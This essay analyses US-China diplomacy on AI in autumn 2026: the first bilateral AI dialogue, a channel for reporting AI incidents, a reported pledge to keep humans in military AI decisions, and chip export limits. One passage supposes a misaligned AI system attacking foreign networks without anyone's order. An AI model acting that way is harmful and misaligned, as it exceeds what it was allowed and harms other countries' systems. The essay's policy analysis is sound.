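The United States and China took a first step during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade consultations. After the visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

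*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a summit without major breakthroughs. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

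Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) concludes that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. Lonergan prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. By that standard, an agreement can succeed even if neither side comes to trust the other's intentions.

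If a misaligned system attacked foreign networks, an incident channel could be valuable because the system's owner could use it to quickly tell the rival that nobody had ordered the attack. The rival would still have to decide whether to believe this. The American-Soviet hotline, set up after the Cuban crisis, carried messages between two governments, and each knew who was on the other end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

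The way governments use the channel could itself become a signal. A rival learns little from a government that reports only incidents newspapers have already covered. Admitting to a failure that nobody abroad had noticed is more informative, because a government that wanted only to look careful would be less willing to accept the embarrassment and give its rival a chance to exploit the weakness.

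### What followed in November

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the next round of dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would let each country look for the same dangers in its own models.

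Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to military force in general.

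The Chinese account is much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. The report does not mention a military agreement. Neither report mentions a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or any progress on the incident channel.

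Even if both leaders made the promise Bessent described, a rival could hardly check whether it was kept. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests, in a few seconds each, is only formally involved in the decision. The software might also allow a commander to switch off the approval requirement during a war. The pledge constrains both leaders a little, since breaking it would embarrass them, but it is close to the weak end of Kydd's scale.

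Other American moves that week made reassurance harder. On the Monday before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the summit Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Bessent then told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

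The chip limits and the talks may both serve American security, and Bessent saw no conflict between them. A Chinese official who already believes that safety talk is a way to hold China back will probably give more weight to the chip limits, which hurt China immediately. An American official can be just as sceptical of Xi's call for human control, because Xi gave up nothing by making it. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If their governments have by then named the people who will answer the incident channel and agreed on what they must report, each will at least be able to check whether the other keeps its promise.
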